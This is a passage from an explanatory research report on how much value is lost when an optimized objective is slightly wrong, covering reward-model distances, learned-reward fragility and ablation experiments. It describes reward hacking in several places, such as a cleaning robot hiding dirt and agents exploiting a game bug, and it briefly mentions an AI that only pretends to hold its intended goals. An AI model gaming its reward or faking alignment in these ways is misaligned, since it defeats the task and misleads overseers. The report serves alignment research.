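With many weights and many directions of movement, the formula becomes ½(Gδ)ᵀH⁻¹(Gδ), where δ lists the errors in the weights, G contains how much each weight tilts the proxy in each direction, and H is the matrix of curvatures.

In the two-attribute world, t is the spending moved from beauty to happiness. The best plan spends 10 on each, so g is about 0.144 and h is about 0.0289. The formula gives a loss of 0.36e², which matches the exact result for small cuts.

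Percentages of total value depend on an arbitrary zero, so it helps to express each loss as the budget cut that would do the same harm. Halving the weight on beauty does as much harm as a 6% budget cut, while omitting beauty, with a floor of 0, does as much harm as a 56% cut. The 6% figure doesn't rise merely because there are more attributes to care about. If many attributes share a budget in the same way and each weight is off by about 20% at random, the loss is equivalent to a budget cut of about 2%.

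The formula also shows where the argument fails. A smaller curvature makes the loss larger because the optimizer moves farther. On Neth's straight frontier the curvature is zero, which is why the whole budget could switch at once. The smoothness argument therefore needs diminishing returns, so that each further increase in one attribute takes more resources than the last. Many real goods have diminishing returns, but a good that could be copied without limit using few resources would not.

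### Wrong weights and missing attributes

Psychologists found a similar flatness in the 1970s when they studied how to predict an outcome from several measurements. In *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (1976), Howard Wainer asked how much accuracy a forecaster loses by giving every measurement the same weight. If there are three uncorrelated measurements, and the correct weight for each could be anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75, the correct weights explain about 81% of the variation in the outcome on average. Using 0.5 for all three explains 75%.

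Robyn Dawes gave evidence from real cases in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). One task was to predict how highly professors at the University of Oregon would later rate their graduate students, using the students' test scores, college grades and the quality of their college. Predictions from the best-fitting weights had a correlation of 0.54 with the ratings. Equal weights reached 0.48, and random weights with the right signs averaged 0.39. The admissions committee's judgments reached only 0.19. Equal weights lost more in a task that separated neurotic from psychotic patients by their scores on a personality test, where they reached 0.34 and the best-fitting weights reached 0.46.

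Detlof von Winterfeldt and Ward Edwards called this pattern a flat maximum and found it in other kinds of decisions. In some perception experiments, for example, people earn money for correctly reporting a faint signal. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards pointed out in 1982 that a person's expected earnings hardly change if they are somewhat too willing or too reluctant to say they noticed it.

All of this work takes the list of attributes as given. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan concluded in 1974 that the trick was to know which variables to look at and then how to add. This suggests that wrong weights are less of a concern, but that a missing attribute may be more serious.

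Decision analysts, including F. Hutton Barron in a 1987 article in *Decision Sciences*, went on to study choices with missing attributes. A small calculation shows when omitting an attribute loses a lot of value. Suppose a tenant cares equally about quiet and light, which both follow bell curves, and picks the highest-scoring flat from a list. The share of the best flat's advantage over a random pick that the tenant can expect to keep then equals the correlation between the scores they use and the true value, regardless of the list's length.

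| How quiet and light go together | Retained value with the weight on light halved | Retained value with light omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly together (correlation 0.8) | 99% | 95% |
| Unrelated (0) | 95% | 71% |
| Strongly opposed (−0.8) | 71% | 32% |

A tenant who forgets about light will still mostly get it if quiet flats are usually light too. But if quiet flats are usually dark, forgetting about light loses about two thirds of the possible gain, and even halving the weight given to light loses 29%.

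This limits what the prediction studies can show about powerful optimizers. Those studies score every case in a data set, including many that no optimizer would choose. An optimizer discards options that are worse on every attribute, and among those that remain, more of one attribute usually means less of another. The proportion view then depends on the curvature of the frontier, which kept the loss from a halved weight below 3% in the two-attribute world even though the attributes traded off directly. The view has less support when the objective omits an attribute altogether.

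### What kinds of errors does training produce?

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, doubts that machine learning leaves attributes out in this way. Grace questioned the fragility argument in *But exactly how complex and fragile?* (2019) and returned to it in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). In the usual examples of fragility, such as a mind with every human value except boredom, one component of value is missing entirely. Grace says these examples imply little about smaller errors, which are more relevant for a system trained on a lot of data to imitate something.

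Grace compares human values to faces, which one could also call fragile, since a drawing without a nose doesn't look much like a face. But image generators trained on photographs almost never leave out noses. A child drawing from memory might, and someone writing down human values from memory might similarly forget boredom. Grace guesses that writing values down seemed closer to the plan in 2009, when Yudkowsky published *Value is Fragile*, and that people kept his conclusion after the methods changed.

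Grace also argues that human values cover a range rather than a single point. People would probably still differ somewhat after long reflection, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. Handing decisions to an AI with values in that range would be no worse, on average, than handing them to another human. The question is then how close an AI's values need to be, and more training data should bring them closer.

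The standard reply is that a generator learns what faces are like and produces a typical one, whereas an optimizer searches for whatever scores highest. The image that scores highest on a network trained to recognize faces looks nothing like a face. A learned objective could go wrong in the same way, by scoring ordinary outcomes correctly but giving some very strange outcome a higher score than any of them.

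Defenders of the comparison answer that nobody has to build a planner like that. Setting the random input of a face generator to its central value gives a normal face, and more computation makes the images more realistic rather than more extreme. A planner could use one network to generate realistic plans and a second to steer toward the good ones. This is a fair answer, but people will want a powerful system to find plans much better than typical ones, and the second network will then have to rate plans unlike any in its training data. If it rates them badly, the result may be a realistic plan for something terrible, much as an image generator asked for a happy person might produce a lifelike picture of a corpse. Developers could keep retraining the second network as the first improves, provided they notice its mistakes in time.

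Grace mentions once seeing a generated face made of neon green goo. One such face among many is only a curiosity to someone browsing the pictures, but if the objective gave it the highest score, an optimizer would produce it every time. The comparison is good evidence that training rarely drops a major feature, but much weaker evidence about what an optimizer will find among the rare errors that remain.

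A system might also learn human values accurately but not pursue them. Grace grants that training might produce a system that only pretends to have the intended goals, in which case its real goals could be almost anything. The loss could then be large even if the system's learned description of human values were only slightly wrong.

Finally, Grace asks what a slight but disastrous difference in values would look like. Would it be a slightly different concept of justice, or a little too much weight on satisfaction compared with joy? In later work on means and ends, Marklund and colleagues give one answer that doesn't require a missing attribute. An agent could overvalue a step toward a goal and never move on from it.

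### Safety without exactly right values

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith (2025), a philosopher who was about to join the AI company Anthropic, defends a different kind of tolerance for error. He responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training will give AI systems strange drives and that powerful systems with such drives would leave a future worthless to humans. Carlsmith accepts for the sake of argument that extreme optimization of long-term goals that aren't exactly right destroys nearly all value. But he thinks developers should build systems that follow instructions safely, and he expects this approach to tolerate much larger errors.

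The difference lies in what the system evaluates. Someone who refuses to lie asks whether a particular action would be a lie. They don't try to minimize the number of lies in the world, and may refuse to tell one lie now even if this leads them to tell five later. Carlsmith wants an AI to treat its instructions the same way, by asking whether an action follows them and accepting shutdown even though it will follow no instructions afterwards. Such a system might still pursue a long-term result, but only to follow an instruction.

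An error in this kind of motivation matters only if the system encounters a dangerous option and the error leads it to take that option. Developers can make such situations rarer by limiting what the system can do. Carlsmith compares this with image classifiers, which are reliable enough for practical use even though they make mistakes on specially altered pictures that would fool no human. In terms of the guarantee above, the motivation no longer has to be accurate in every situation that a plan could lead to, only in the dangerous ones that actually arise.

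Carlsmith acknowledges several difficulties with this approach. People will want some systems to pursue long-term results persistently, and a rule against breaking the law makes it harder to earn money when a crime would be profitable. A system that wants the result badly enough may look for a harmful route that its rules don't cover. Strange motivations also make it harder to predict how a system will behave in new situations. Carlsmith thinks the approach might work but says that relying on it with systems smarter than humans is extremely dangerous.

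This argument is a reason not to build the kind of optimizer for which small errors in value would matter most. It doesn't show that value itself is robust, so it is compatible with either view of the loss curve. An experiment that optimizes an altered objective as hard as possible would test the fragility thesis but not Carlsmith's proposal.

### What the proportion view predicts

If the proportion view is right, small errors in a weight should lose very little value, and halving the error should cut the loss to about a quarter. An experimenter could test this by cutting the weight by 10%, 20% and 40%, then by larger amounts in case the loss jumps suddenly, as it does on Neth's straight frontier. Losses should rise more steeply for objectives whose returns diminish slowly.

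Omitting an attribute completely should cause larger losses, especially when the missing attribute competes with the ones that remain. It should still leave a good part of the possible gain unless the attribute's floor is very low. Supporters of the view would add that deliberately omitting an attribute is the wrong way to test a trained system. In a fairer experiment, researchers would also train several reward models on different amounts of human judgment, optimize each one, and compare the losses, which should shrink as the amount of data grows.

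The most informative measurement may be the proxy's error at the outcome the optimizer reaches. If the proportion view is right, this error should be about as small as the error on ordinary test examples, even under strong optimization. If it is many times larger and keeps growing as the optimizer gets stronger, a low test error is a poor predictor of the eventual loss. Finding this pattern in reward models that agreed closely with people on fresh examples would be strong evidence against the view.

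## The view that the answer depends on how the error is measured

Proponents of both views so far treat the meaning of a "slightly" wrong objective as settled. The error in the three-state world was tiny compared with the largest reward but large compared with the gap between policies, so either side could cite it as an example.

Supporters of the third view think this ambiguity is general. They would ask under which measures of distance between objectives human value is fragile, rather than simply whether it is fragile. Two contracts that differ only by the word "not" are close when measured by the number of letters changed but far apart in meaning. Similarly, a neural network may represent two futures as nearly the same when a person would see them as completely different.

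The new question is attractive in practice because the scenario can determine the measure of error. If one AI system became far more capable than everything else, the relevant measure would depend on what that system treats as similar. If competing companies ran the economy with AI, the measure might depend on money, because the companies would treat outcomes with similar profits as similar.

Critics object that the distance between two objectives can't determine the loss on its own, since the same error does more harm under a stronger optimizer. The usual answer is to include facts like the optimizer's strength in the feasible set rather than in the measure. That works for a perfect maximizer but less well for real training, where the harm from an error also depends on the starting model, as Shang and colleagues showed.

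Optimists add that machine learning is good at learning measures of similarity, since no simple rule for comparing photographs ever worked as well as a trained network. Critics reply that a network learns whichever similarities help it predict, and nobody can yet check that these match the similarities people care about. People also agree much less about values than about what a tree is, and values concern situations that have never occurred. These are good reasons not to rely on a learned measure, but they don't show that the measure is wrong.

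### Steep directions and flat ones

One proposed criterion is how quickly value falls in each direction away from the best outcome. For a small displacement d, value drops by about ½dᵀHd, where H is the matrix of curvatures from the previous section. The eigenvectors of H are the directions to check, and each eigenvalue measures how steeply value falls in that direction. If the feasible set only allows movement in directions with eigenvalues near zero, any feasible outcome close to the best one is almost as good. For example, a cook with a slightly wrong recipe can't do much harm to a guest with a nut allergy if the kitchen contains no nuts.

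By this criterion, the steep directions are the dangerous ones, whereas the previous section's formula, g²e²/(2h), gives a smaller loss when the curvature h is larger. Both results are correct and differ only in how the error is measured.

Suppose value has a curvature of 1 in one direction and 100 in another. If errors are measured by how far they move the outcome, an error of 0.1 reduces value by 0.005 in the first direction and by 0.5 in the second. If they are measured by how much they tilt the objective, an error of 1 moves the outcome by 1 in the first direction, which reduces value by 0.5, but by only 0.01 in the second, which reduces value by 0.005. Which direction is more fragile therefore depends on the measure, and neither measure is obviously wrong.

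The criterion applies only near the best outcome. It can't detect a distant spike, and it assumes that value is smooth.

### A hundred flats

Developers usually test a proxy on a sample of cases and report its average error. Suppose a tenant is choosing among 100 flats whose true values are the whole numbers from 1 to 100, and consider three proxies that are each off by an average of one point per flat.

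| Proxy | Average error | Pairs ranked correctly | Correlation with true value | Value of chosen flat | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 1 to every flat | 1 | 100% | 1 | 100 | 0 |
| Scores the best flat at 0 | 1 | 98% | 0.94 | 99 | 1 |
| Scores the worst flat at 101 | 1 | 98% | 0.94 | 1 | 99 |

Average error counts the added point as a mistake, although it changes no decision. Correlation and the share of correctly ranked pairs ignore the added point, but they give the same scores to a proxy that loses the tenant one point and a proxy that loses 99. The angle between objectives doesn't distinguish these proxies either, because the correlation is the cosine of that angle when each objective is written as a list of 100 numbers with its average subtracted. The angle is about 20° for both harmful proxies. All these measures ignore where in the ranking a mistake falls. The largest single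 error limits regret, as the previous section explained, but here that limit is 200 points, about twice the worst possible loss.

Adding more flats makes the problem worse. With a million flats and the same kind of mistake, the correlation is above 0.99999, and the tenant still gets the worst flat.

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024), Fluri, Lang and colleagues prove that a low enough average error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed average error, some realistic distribution of test data allows high regret. For example, if the tester samples the flats evenly, an average error below 0.99 rules out choosing the worst flat, but if that flat makes up only one in 10,000 test cases, the average error has to be below about 0.01 to rule it out. They also find similar problems when training penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point, a common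 safeguard for language models.

### Distances designed for rewards

When an agent acts over many steps, two reward functions can look very different and still favor the same behavior. If a hiking club pays members for every meter they climb and charges them the same amount for every meter they descend, a round trip earns nothing, so the payments don't favor any round trip over another. Potential shaping generalizes this by adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount factor. This addition never changes which policies are best.

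*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposed a distance called EPIC that ignores such differences. EPIC first removes the shaping from both rewards, then computes their correlation ρ over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 to 1.

EPIC can find errors that watching an agent would miss. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks C above B. The agent still goes to A, so the error doesn't show until A becomes unavailable and the agent picks C.

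Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret of the proxy's best policy is at most 16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ), where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖ is the size of the true reward, and K grows if the trained agents visit some transitions much more often than the coverage distribution does. A developer therefore needs some idea of which transitions the agents will visit.

A maze reward called Mirage shows how the measured error can depend on the movements used to measure it. Mirage matches the true reward except near one spot behind a wall, where it gives more reward than the goal does. Measured on random movement, its distance from the true reward was 0.017, compared with 0.069 for a reward learned from preference comparisons. But agents trained on Mirage had an average return of −30.4, compared with −5.6 for the learned reward and −5.2 for the true one. Measured on a mix of random movement and an expert's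 route, Mirage's distance rose to 0.397. On the expert's route alone, it was almost zero, because an expert never goes near the spot.

EPIC has another weakness. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that its guarantee depends on the size of the rewards, which may be enormous compared with the differences between policies. In the three-state world, suppose the end is worth 1,000, the chance of leaving the common state is 1 in 1,000, and the proxy gives the means 1 instead of −1. A patient agent then stops at the means forever, which is the worst policy available. The true and proxy rewards, (0, −1, 1000) and (0, 1, 1000), are almost perfectly correlated, so with even coverage of the three states the EPIC distance is only about 0.0009. The guarantee still holds, but it allows a loss of 8 or more per step when the best and worst policies differ by only 2.

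STARC is a family of distances that takes the environment into account. One version replaces each reward with the advantage of each action, meaning how much better or worse it is than acting at random from the same state. It then rescales both results to the same size and measures how far apart they are. For the three-state example this gives about 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, a clear warning. (These distances are fresh calculations, for an agent that barely discounts the future.)

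Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance gives both an upper and a lower bound on worst-case regret. Regret here is the loss from switching from one policy to another that the proxy rates at least as highly, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. The largest possible regret is at most one constant times the distance and at least another constant times the distance. Any other measure with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

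The guarantee is impressive, but the flats example shows two limits. First, both harmful proxies are 0.17 from the true objective because STARC accounts for every switch that raises the proxy score. One of them scores the best flat at 0 and the worst at 1, so swapping the best for the worst raises the score. A tenant who always takes the top-scoring flat would never make that swap, though a less thorough one might. Second, the constants depend on the environment. With a million flats, the distance falls to 0.0017 although the proxy can still cause a total loss, so the constant in the upper bound must be at least 577.

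Skalse and colleagues tested 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments and found that this version of STARC had a correlation of 0.86 with regret, compared with 0.78 for EPIC. Larger environments are harder because STARC has to be estimated from samples. For a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between two equivalent rewards was 0.90 instead of the correct 0, though the estimates still put the test rewards in the expected order.

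### Learned rewards that work only once

In preference-based reward learning, developers often train an agent and its reward together, then judge the reward by how well that agent behaves. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) used a stricter test in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They froze the finished reward, trained new agents on it from scratch, and scored them on the true reward.

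One of the tasks McKinney and colleagues used was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged body learns to run. When the original agent had more training between rounds of comparisons, it ran better, but new agents trained on the resulting reward ran worse. They suggest that the well-trained agent produced mostly good running, so the comparisons contained little information about how to improve from bad running, which is where a new agent starts.

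In a simpler task, an agent had to stay in the inner of two rooms. The original agents rarely visited the outer room, and the learned reward sometimes gave very high scores to places there. Some new agents did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five reward networks, every new agent did at least as well as the original. Averaging made hardly any difference to the original agents, so the usual test would not have shown its benefit.

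These environments are small and have simple true rewards, and the harm from extra training didn't appear in the room task. Still, others have seen similar failures. In the maze experiments, Gleave and colleagues found that agents trained alongside two rewards learned from demonstrations had returns of about −5, while new agents trained on the same rewards had returns of about −27 and −31. *EvIL* (2024) reports that when agents are retrained on rewards learned from demonstrations by conventional methods, they consistently fall short of optimal, even in the original environment.

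How well a hand-written reward works can also depend on the learner. Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, compared 5,196 rewards for a small game about finding food and water. When they changed the learning algorithm or its settings, the new ranking of the rewards was largely uncorrelated with the old one. A distance between two objectives can't capture this effect, because only the learner changes.

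### Small mistakes about people

An error can also arise before there is a proxy to measure. Inverse reinforcement learning infers what someone wants from what they do, using an assumed model of how people's wants lead to their actions. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study how far the inferred reward can be from the true one, measured by STARC distance, when that model is slightly wrong.

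Suppose the method assumes a discount factor of 0.99 but the person's is 0.98. Shaping with a factor of 0.98 doesn't affect the person's behavior, so the method can't determine whether the true reward includes it. But the shaping doesn't cancel under a factor of 0.99. It leaves a difference of 0.01 times Φ, and Φ can be arbitrarily large. Skalse and Abate prove that, however small the mismatch in discount factors, the method can't guarantee a distance below 0.5, at which the two rewards are nearly unrelated. The same holds for small mistakes about how actions affect the world. In the most common model, a mistake about how randomly the person acts does no harm.

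They also prove that for a wide class of behavior models, arbitrarily small changes in observed behavior can lead to very different rewards. People who barely care which policy they follow act almost at random, so people with opposite faint preferences act almost alike. Because STARC ignores the overall size of a reward, it rates these preferences as opposites. The absolute loss in such a case may be small, which makes the theorem less alarming.

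These are all worst-case results over a very wide range of possible rewards. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the range might avoid some of them, if the true reward stays within it. They show that inferences can go badly wrong even with a nearly correct model of people, but not how often this happens.

### Do benchmark scores predict the results of training?

For language models, the standard measure of a reward model is accuracy, the share of test cases in which it gives the better response the higher score. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested whether accuracy predicts regret. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped at random. They used each model in turn as the gold reward model, with the other nine as proxies. They measured success by retained value, with the starting language model as the baseline.

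A reward model's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with retained value under best-of-n sampling, which generates several responses and keeps the highest-scoring one. The correlation was 0.61 under PPO, a reinforcement-learning method that changes the model that writes the responses. Reward models with similar accuracy often led to quite different results. For PPO, accuracy was a better predictor when the test compared very good responses with middling ones, probably because PPO pushes the model toward very good responses.

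Random label flips are only one kind of error, and reward models in use differ in many other ways. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) evaluated more than 100 reward models on mostly new human prompts. The scores strongly predicted results from best-of-n sampling. They predicted PPO results less well, because performance could drop significantly if the reward model and the trained model came from different model families. Choosing the highest-scoring reward model therefore doesn't guarantee a good result.

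Training can also be slow with an accurate reward model. If the model scores good answers at 0.51 and bad ones at 0.50, it ranks every pair correctly but provides only a weak training signal. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training is slow when the scores barely vary across the starting model's outputs, and that a less accurate reward model can therefore give better results. The value lost this way comes from too little optimization, but a tester could easily blame a faulty objective.

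The sharpest contrast comes from *R-Align* (2026), which trained the same 8-billion-parameter language model separately with two reward models that had similar benchmark scores. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one language model kept improving while the other's performance collapsed across general, science, coding and instruction-following tests. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also found that a higher benchmark score didn't necessarily mean better results after training. Training with its smallest reward model (7 billion parameters) tended to raise scores by making answers longer, while training with a 72-billion-parameter one kept their length much more stable.

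Results after PPO seem hardest to predict for individual tastes. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow one user's preferences. Its ranking of reward models had a correlation of 0.37 with their ranking after PPO, compared with 0.14 and 0.03 for two earlier benchmarks. These figures are very rough, because all three are rounded multiples of 1/35, as they would be if only six models were ranked.

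These studies support the third view over a simple version of the proportion view. Accuracy on ordinary examples helps predict the loss, especially when optimization is mild, but two equally accurate reward models can lead to opposite results.

### What "slightly wrong" should mean

A loss curve needs a scale for the size of the error, and it is easy to choose one that makes the curve uninformative. If experimenters measure an error by the harm it could do, as STARC nearly does, the worst-case loss is proportional to the error by construction. The curve then can't test the fragility thesis, and the open question is how small training can make the error. If they measure the average error on ordinary outputs, the same error can mean almost no loss or a total loss, as with the flats.

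A better way to measure error in an ablation experiment is by the size of the edit, such as the fraction cut from a weight, with complete removal as the maximum. Experimenters can set this before they optimize anything, and it is close to what the original thesis meant by a mind with one value missing. To compare attributes, they should also report how much of the variation in true value among feasible outcomes each one accounts for. Otherwise, removing a trivial concern would count as just as large an error as removing a vital one.

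Researchers should then measure the disagreement between the proxy and the true objective on both the starting model's outputs and the optimized model's. If two proxies look equally good at the start but one loses far more value, the second measurement should show where that proxy disagrees with the true objective. If the proxy is a learned reward, they should also learn it from scratch several times, because the same method can give very different results. In the room experiment, new agents trained on some of the learned rewards beat the original agents, while those trained on others earned almost nothing.

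## Whether a missing concern does more damage than a wrong weight

Leaving an attribute out cuts its weight to zero, which for a perfect optimizer is at least as harmful as any smaller cut. Suppose true value is A + B, where B is the attribute and A is everything else. If the weight on B is cut by a fraction e, the optimizer reaches the outcome with the highest A + (1 − e)B. A deeper cut leads to an outcome that scores no higher on this measure and has no more B, so its true value is no higher either.

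The damage also has a limit. With B omitted, the optimizer picks the outcome with the most A, so any loss has to come from B and can't exceed the gap between B's highest and lowest possible values. Whoever builds a simulation sets that gap, so the result depends partly on their choice.

It is still unclear how much more damage an omission does in practice than a wrong weight, especially when the errors affect different attributes and training is imperfect. The proportion view predicts a large difference, while the collapse view predicts that some omissions lose nearly all the value.

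### Nine wrong rewards

Pan and colleagues ran the closest early experiment, using four simulations. In the traffic simulation, the agent drives a few cars among simulated human drivers, either past an on-ramp or through a bottleneck that narrows from four lanes to one. In the COVID simulation, which uses data from Austin, Texas, the agent can tighten or loosen social distancing rules each day by moving between five levels. In the glucose simulation, the agent decides every five minutes how much insulin to give a patient with type 1 diabetes. In the Atari game *Riverraid*, the agent flies a plane over a river and shoots enemies.

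Pan and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on each faulty reward, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. The table sorts their nine rewards by the kinds of error defined earlier.

| Simulation | Error in the proxy | Kind of error | Did true reward fall in larger networks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too lightly | Mis-weighting | No |
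| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too lightly | Mis-weighting | Yes, suddenly |
| COVID | Penalizes harm to health too lightly | Mis-weighting | No |
| *Riverraid* | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Mis-weighting | No |
| COVID | Ignores political cost | Omission | Yes, suddenly |
| Glucose | Uses health risk instead of treatment cost | Wrong measure | Yes, gradually |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Wrong measure | Yes, suddenly |
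| *Riverraid* | Rewards survival with little shooting instead of points | Wrong measure | No |
| Traffic | Monitors speed only near the merge | Narrow domain | Yes, suddenly |

True reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and for four of them it dropped sharply once networks passed a certain size. It fell for one of the four proxies with wrong weights, compared with four of the five with other errors.

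This fits the proportion view, but the evidence is weak. If the kind of error had no effect on harm, a split at least this uneven in the same direction would still occur one time in six. Only one of the nine errors is a clear omission, although the glucose proxy is partly an omission because it ignores the price of insulin. The errors also aren't matched for size, so a mis-weighting may have done less harm because it was a smaller change.

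Two of the three "harmless" mis-weightings may not be harmless. The smooth-movement proxy in *Riverraid* was judged harmless in a test of network size, but when Pan and colleagues trained an agent on it for longer, true reward rose at first and then fell as the proxy reward kept rising. In another part of the study, one of them labeled agents as acceptable or problematic by comparing their true rewards. Seven of the ten agents trained on a mis-weighted proxy for the on-ramp, apparently the one that penalizes acceleration too lightly, were labeled problematic. The labels were relative, so they don't prove that the wrong weight caused the problem. But if both cases count as harmful, three of the four mis-weightings do damage, and the contrast with the other errors almost disappears.

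The other *Riverraid* proxy discouraged shooting, but it was harmless because larger networks flew better, survived longer and earned points by passing checkpoints. This had little to do with the proxy's accuracy. However, some agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting.

### The missing political cost

In the COVID simulation, the proxy includes infections and the severity of restrictions but not the political cost of imposing them. Larger networks learned to tighten restrictions earlier than smaller ones. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but it required strict rules when the public could see few signs of an epidemic. Testing more frequently, which gave the agent better information, left the proxy reward about the same and slightly lowered the true reward. More precise control of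 the cars had a similar effect in the traffic simulation.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026), a later study that uses the same simulation, lists the weights in the true reward as 10 for infections, 10 for political cost, 0.1 for keeping restrictions low and 0.01 for changing them smoothly. The proxy therefore omits one of the two terms with the largest weights.

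Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, provide the figures needed to calculate retained value. They started from a reasonable base policy in each simulation, such as a model of ordinary human driving, and trained agents on either the proxy or the true reward. In the COVID simulation, the base policy had a true reward of −12.26. Training on the true reward raised this to −2.65, while training on the proxy lowered it to −29.57. Retained value is the change from proxy training divided by the change from true-reward training, which is −17.31/9.61, or about −180%.

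They also trained agents with a penalty for straying from the base policy. The table gives the retained value for both kinds of training, calculated for this report from their median results. The tomato simulation is a small grid in which a robot should water plants, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a spot where all the plants look watered.

| Simulation | Error in the proxy | Retained value, no penalty | Retained value, best penalty |
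|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Speed instead of commute time | −4,081% | 84% |
| COVID | Political cost omitted | −180% | 21% |
| Glucose | Treatment cost instead of health | −1,803% | 86% |
| Tomatoes | Appearance instead of watering | −131% | 124% |

Without the penalty, every proxy led to a worse outcome than the base policy did. The traffic figure is so extreme partly because human driving was already close to the best result, which left little to gain, so comparing the size of the losses across rows is risky. The last figure exceeds 100% because the agent trained on the true reward didn't find the best policy.

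The right-hand column is more informative. With the three wrong measures, staying close to the base policy recovered most of the possible gain, but with the omission it recovered only about a fifth. This is probably because speed is a good guide to commute time as long as people drive normally, whereas a reward with no political term gives the agent no reason to reduce political cost, however close it stays to the base policy. These results are best cases because Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the type and strength of the penalty. None of their proxies was a mis-weighting, so the results don't compare a missing concern with a wrong weight, which is the comparison that matters most here.

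### Warning signs

Pan and colleagues tested whether a proxy does harm only when it is weakly correlated with the true reward. They took one snapshot of each agent from the first 1% of its training and another from when its proxy reward was highest, and measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 runs of each snapshot. The correlation was lower in the later snapshots but usually still strongly positive, even for agents whose true reward had fallen. The one exception was the on-ramp proxy that rewards speed, for which the correlation was negative.

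The correlation was still somewhat useful, because the proxies with the highest correlations did no harm and the one with a negative correlation did the most harm. But a positive correlation among one agent's runs can't rule out a loss, because all of those runs may be worse than another agent's, even if the runs with higher proxy rewards are better than the rest.

Pan and colleagues also tested automatic detectors, which compare an agent's choices with those of a smaller, trusted agent. One detector averaged the differences over a whole run. It scored a problematic agent higher than an acceptable one 81% and 89% of the time for the two mis-weighted traffic proxies, but only 45% of the time for the COVID omission, slightly worse than guessing. A detector based on the range of the differences reached 88% for the omission but only 76% and 74% for the mis-weightings. These figures are rough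 because each test had just 10 to 13 agents, but they suggest that a check designed to catch wrong weights could fail to detect a missing concern.

### Concerns that nobody thought of

Designers often leave out a concern because it never occurred to them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) argues that the resulting side effects are likely to be bad on average, since they disturb a status quo that may already reflect what people want.

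In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues simulate a designer who forgets about lava. The robot has to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. Its training map contains only dirt, grass and the target, but 5% of the test map is lava. In the harder versions, the robot receives 50 measurements of each square instead of a label. In one of these versions, the designer fits a reward to 1,000 samples of the familiar terrain, and lava gets whatever score the fitted formula produces.

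An ablation sets the missing weight to zero, but a learned reward can give a forgotten attribute an arbitrary weight, so lava might even score higher than dirt. Robots that took such rewards literally entered lava more often than robots that treated the reward as evidence of what the designer wanted and planned for the worst plausible interpretation. But the cautious robots would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues counted the runs that touched lava, so their results measure how often the omission mattered but not how much value was lost.

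How severe an omission looks can depend entirely on the scoring. In one of the *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues give an agent 50 points for reaching a goal and take away a point for every step. A hidden score also deducts 5 points for pushing a box against a wall and 10 for pushing it into a corner, where the agent can't get it out again. Two standard learning algorithms ignored the box's position and took the quicker route. The omission can lose at most 10 points, whereas standing still for all 100 steps loses 100. If standing still is the baseline, an agent that takes the quickest route retains at least 90% of the possible gain. If the deduction had been 1,000 points because the box contained something irreplaceable, the same behavior would count as a catastrophe.

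A recent cleaning simulation had the opposite result. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) trained a robot with a sensor that can't distinguish clean floor from dirt under a rug. The robot scored 23 out of a possible 24 on the sensor's reward but put none of the four pieces of dirt in the bin. Its true reward was zero because the true reward counts only dirt in the bin, which the sensor's reward leaves out.

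The sensor's reward didn't conflict much with real cleaning. Across 20 layouts, a hand-written policy that carried dirt to the bin averaged 23.9 on the sensor's reward, and one that covered the dirt up averaged 24, but hiding the dirt was easier. When Osei added a penalty for hiding or abandoning dirt, along with examples of real cleaning, the trained robot delivered two of the four pieces. Both training results come from a single layout.

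Omissions also did avoidable damage in SafeLife, a set of much larger and more chaotic grid worlds. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) rewarded agents for building or removing certain patterns but not for leaving the green ones alone. They measured the damage by comparing the green patterns at the end of each run with what would have been there without the agent. A penalty for changing what the agent could achieve later, which did not mention green patterns, cut the damage by 25% to 72% across four tasks. In the hardest task, it cut the damage by 61% and the agent earned 11% more of its ordinary reward.

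In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, omitting an attribute does damage because attributes compete for resources, but the agents that Turner and colleagues tested destroyed many patterns without gaining anything. An omitted attribute can therefore be damaged even when protecting it would barely reduce reward. This kind of damage may be easier to prevent, though Turner and colleagues still found that preventing it reduced reward in one task.

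### When the wrong weight is worse

The argument at the start of this section applies to weights that are too small. A weight that is too large, or has the wrong sign, can do more damage than leaving the term out.

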